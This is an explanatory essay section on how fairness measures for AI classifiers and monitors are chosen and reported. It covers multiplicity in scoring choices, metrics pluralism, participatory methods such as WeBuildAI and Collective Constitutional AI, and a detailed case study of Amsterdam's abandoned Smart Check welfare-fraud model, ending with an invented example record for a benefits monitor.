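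Simson and colleagues also listed three decisions about how to test a finished model. An evaluator could compare every racial group separately or compare the majority with everyone else, keep or drop small groups, and use the whole population or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score one model on one metric. They found that the scores could differ vastly, so a developer who wants a flattering result could keep the same metric and report the best of the 28 scores.

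A useful report lists the measurement choices that change whether a monitor passes. The percentage of combinations it passes under is much less informative, because it depends on how finely the team divided the options. Suppose a monitor passes under one definition of fairness and fails under another, so it passes under half of them. If the team adds three minor variants of the first definition and the monitor passes under those too, it now passes under four of the five definitions, although the monitor hasn't changed.

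The method can test only the choices that somebody lists. Simson and colleagues vary many choices but never the outcome that the model predicts, which was the choice that mattered most in the healthcare algorithm. Somebody also has to decide which options are defensible. For example, testing only in Los Angeles makes sense for a tool that will be used only there, but looks like cheating for a national one.

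Cost also limits the method, because nobody can afford to train 61,440 chatbots to see how each choice of reward affects them. Rescoring a finished system costs little, though, and METR did a small version of this when it analysed Anthropic's speed-up in several ways.

### Show several measures and keep the disagreement

If the verdict depends on which measure is chosen, the team can publish the competing measures side by side. Gasser and colleagues, in Issues in Science and Technology, call this metrics pluralism. For a hiring system, they suggest separate figures for accuracy, equal selection rates, and whether performance holds up with different sets of applicants. A combined score would hide that a system had improved on one of these measures and worsened on another.

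The obvious objection is that whoever selects the measures still decides. If the dashboard has five panels, its designer has left out a sixth, and a manager who looks at the five must still weigh them somehow. This is correct, and no layout avoids it. But separate figures let readers apply their own weights, and the team can make that easier by publishing the point at which the answer changes. Suppose that one setting of a safety classifier gives 900 false alarms and 20 misses, and another gives 400 false alarms and 45 misses. The first setting avoids 25 misses at the price of 500 false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than

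$$\frac{900-400}{45-20} = 20$$

times as bad as a false alarm. The team doesn't have to persuade readers that the right ratio is 10 or 50. It has to tell them that the answer changes at 20. Sometimes the figures need no weighing at all, because one option is better on every measure that anyone has proposed. As for the missing sixth panel, outsiders can add it only if the team also releases the counts behind the other five.

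Labels can also keep disagreement visible. In *Jury Learning*, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) used a dataset in which many people had rated the toxicity of online comments to train a model that predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment. An operator decides who should sit on a jury, for example how many of its 12 members should be women or Black. The software picks matching annotators, predicts their ratings, and shows the operator the verdict and how the jurors split. When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed for 14% of comments.

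Choosing a jury is still a value judgment, but the operator makes it openly, whereas with ordinary labels it depends on who happened to sign up for the work. The weakness is that no juror actually considers the comment. If only a few members of a group rated comments in the original data, the software has little data for predicting what its members would think, and the operator may wrongly believe that the group has had a say.

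### Ask the people affected

Guessing what affected people want is unreliable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies six points in AI development at which the public could have a say, from authorising the use of a system to adjusting its behaviour once it is running. Before asking people at any of these points, the organisers have to decide which alternatives people can choose from, how they express a preference, and what form the result takes.

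One early attempt, WeBuildAI, was at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food to other organisations. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with its staff, donors, volunteers and recipients. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in things like distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used these choices to build a model of the person's preferences, which the person could check. Participants could also write their own rules instead. For every new donation, each model ranked the recipients, and the software combined the rankings with a Borda count. This is also the voting rule behind reward models, but here the researchers chose it deliberately. The participants decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff nearly half the weight. In tests on past donations, the algorithm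 spread food more evenly than the staff had and sent more of it to poor areas. The staff also discovered inconsistencies in their own decisions.

In metric elicitation, which Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues introduced in 2019, people answer questions about errors rather than cases. Suppose an official says that catching 20 more faulty benefit claims would justify 100 more wrongful investigations. This means the official considers a missed claim at least 5 times as bad as a wrongful investigation. If 200 would be too many, a missed claim is less than 10 times as bad, and if 150 would also be too many, it is less than 7.5 times as bad. After these three answers, the threshold formula for classifiers gives a cut-off between 1/8.5 and 1/6, or roughly 12% to 17%. Each further question halves the remaining range. The mathematics is sound if people answer consistently and care about the errors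 in the simple way that the method assumes. Researchers first implemented the method with real users only in 2022, so there is little evidence on how often people meet these conditions. Two people who both answer consistently can also end up with different cut-offs.

The largest of these exercises is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones, and turned those with broad support into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and did equally well on tests of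 language, mathematics, helpfulness, and harmlessness.

This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public had much say, because Anthropic chose the population and the method, and the model was a research project. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

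Voting on a list has limits even when the organisers honour the result. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) studies systems that use families' rankings to assign pupils to schools. It concludes that ranking fixed options gives people too little say and an unequal one. A family that ranks five schools cannot say that none is acceptable. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) adds that some natural ways of combining preferences are unstable and reward people for answering strategically. It also notes that research on participation rarely deals with people whose values truly conflict, which is when a team most needs help.

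### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years trying to do all this for Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications and picked out those that an investigator should examine. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of faulty applications, and save €2.4 million a year.

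The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age. The city gave journalists its code and documents, and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* publishes the results. These are the original model's figures on four measures.

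| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| People wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fare worse in the second row and non-Dutch applicants in the others. The city was unusually clear about the value judgment behind its choice of measure. It chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted that harm to fall evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which it thought had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable people.

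The city's chosen measure still has a drawback, because the city could meet it while wrongly flagging a larger share of innocent people in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group had done nothing wrong. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, it would have met its standard, but an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of a wrongful flag and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance.

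The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

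To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases hadn't, and less weight to the other cases in each group. This weakened the association in the data between facts common among non-Western applicants and cases that deserved investigation. After retraining, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap the city had never checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

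In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The cut-off for flagging an application was probably too low, since more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have prevented the extra investigations, but Lighthouse could not easily explain why the bias had reversed.

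The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse published the underlying counts, so its version is easier to trust on how the model compared with the old method. On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose that half the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 14.6%, and that gap of 2.6 points would be smaller than its margin of error, about 3.3 points.

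The Participation Council represented benefit recipients and had up to 15 members, including recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and answered its questions. In March 2022 the council advised against Smart Check. It objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also considered the checks disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Elected city councillors did not hear about it until March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

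In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The elected council agreed the following April.

Openness helped a good deal here. The Participation Council's advice changed the model. Testing the caseworkers exposed a bias that nobody had measured, and outsiders found the problem with parents. The city had also said in advance that it would check for bias in the pilot, which made the result hard to ignore.

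But testing couldn't answer the Participation Council's main objection, that the city shouldn't score welfare applicants at all. The city had only invited comments on how to build the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and hadn't applied. Dropping the model didn't settle what was fair either. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

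### What openness costs

Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Most of that would have been needed to build the model anyway, but consultation and testing also take months. A written record takes an afternoon and rescoring a finished model perhaps a few days, so neither needs much justification. Public consultation makes much more sense for a welfare system that will run for years than for a classifier that has to block a new kind of cyberattack immediately. For the classifier, an operator can set a temporary threshold, record the reason, and consult people before making it permanent.

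Publishing a measure also helps people to game it. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the definition and the pass mark while keeping the test questions private. The risk also depends on how easily people can change what is measured. For example, an applicant who knew the 15 facts Smart Check used would have struggled to hide an earlier benefit from the office that had paid it.

Some secrecy protects people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits valuable intellectual property and details that could reveal the company's current protections to attackers, though all full-time employees can read the full version. Anthropic relies on its outside evaluators for the most sensitive material. But a company can usually protect how a safeguard works without hiding which error it prefers or who set the threshold. For example, attackers probably learned little when Anthropic disclosed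 the safety margin in its cybersecurity classifiers.

Consultation can also give a decision legitimacy that it hasn't earned. In its account of Smart Check, Amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the project, but the city ran the pilot against the advice of its Participation Council, which no longer exists. Giving that council a veto would also have been a problem, since nobody elected it and other residents pay for benefits. It would have been better to put the Participation Council's question to elected councillors in 2022, before the city had built anything it wanted to defend. At the least, organisers should tell participants beforehand what their advice can change, and respond to that advice in writing.

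Records also go out of date. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment. It gives none of the pilot's results.

### A record for an invented fraud monitor

Suppose a city has built a monitor that flags benefit claims for investigation. In a trial, investigators also checked all 10,000 claims by hand, without consequences for the claimants. They found mistakes that changed the payment in 600 of the 6,000 claims from people born in the country and in 1,000 of the 4,000 from people born abroad. The city's record might look like this.

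| Entry | What the city wrote |
|---|---|
| Construct | A fair and useful choice of which claims to investigate |
| Proxy | The model's estimate of the chance that a claim contains a mistake big enough to change the payment |
| Harm from a wrongful flag | The claimant waits about three weeks longer for money |
| Harm from a miss | The city overpays by €900 on average, and the claimant may have to repay it |
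| Cut-off | 0.25, which treats a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful flag |
| Result | 960 correct flags, 540 wrongful flags, 640 misses |
| Caseworkers on the same claims | 900 correct flags, 1,100 wrongful flags, 700 misses |
| Rejected cut-off | 0.40, with 300 wrongful flags and 760 misses. Better for anyone who thinks a miss is less than twice as bad as a wrongful flag |
| Fairness limit | One group's rate of wrongful flags may be at most 1.25 times the other's. We borrowed this from the four-fifths rule and have no better reason for it |
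| Rate we compare | Wrongful flags out of all claimants whose claims were correct |
| Rate we rejected | Wrongful flags out of all claimants. **This choice reverses the verdict** |
| Whom we asked | Twelve paid claimants. Nine preferred the rate we compare, and three opposed any monitor |
| Who decided | The elected council, by 23 votes to 18. The head of benefits had recommended the rejected rate |
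| Decision | No launch for six months, while the team tries to reduce wrongful flags for people born abroad |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the benefit rules change |

The council had these figures when it voted. The last column allows for chance.

| Rate of wrongful flags | Born in the country | Born abroad | Ratio | Verdict | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, out of all claimants | 300 of 6,000 = 5.0% | 240 of 4,000 = 6.0% | 1.20 | Pass | 1.02 to 1.42 |
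| Monitor, out of correct claims | 300 of 5,400 = 5.6% | 240 of 3,000 = 8.0% | 1.44 | Fail | 1.22 to 1.70 |
| Caseworkers, out of correct claims | 594 of 5,400 = 11.0% | 506 of 3,000 = 16.9% | 1.53 | Fail | 1.37 to 1.71 |

Both of the monitor's rows count the same 540 wrongly flagged people. The monitor passes when the city divides wrongful flags by all applicants, because more of the people born abroad had made mistakes, and counting them in the total makes wrongful flags look rarer in that group. The 18 councillors who voted the other way also had an argument, because the caseworkers, who will keep choosing the claims for the next six months, wrongly flagged twice as many people as the monitor and treated the two groups less equally.
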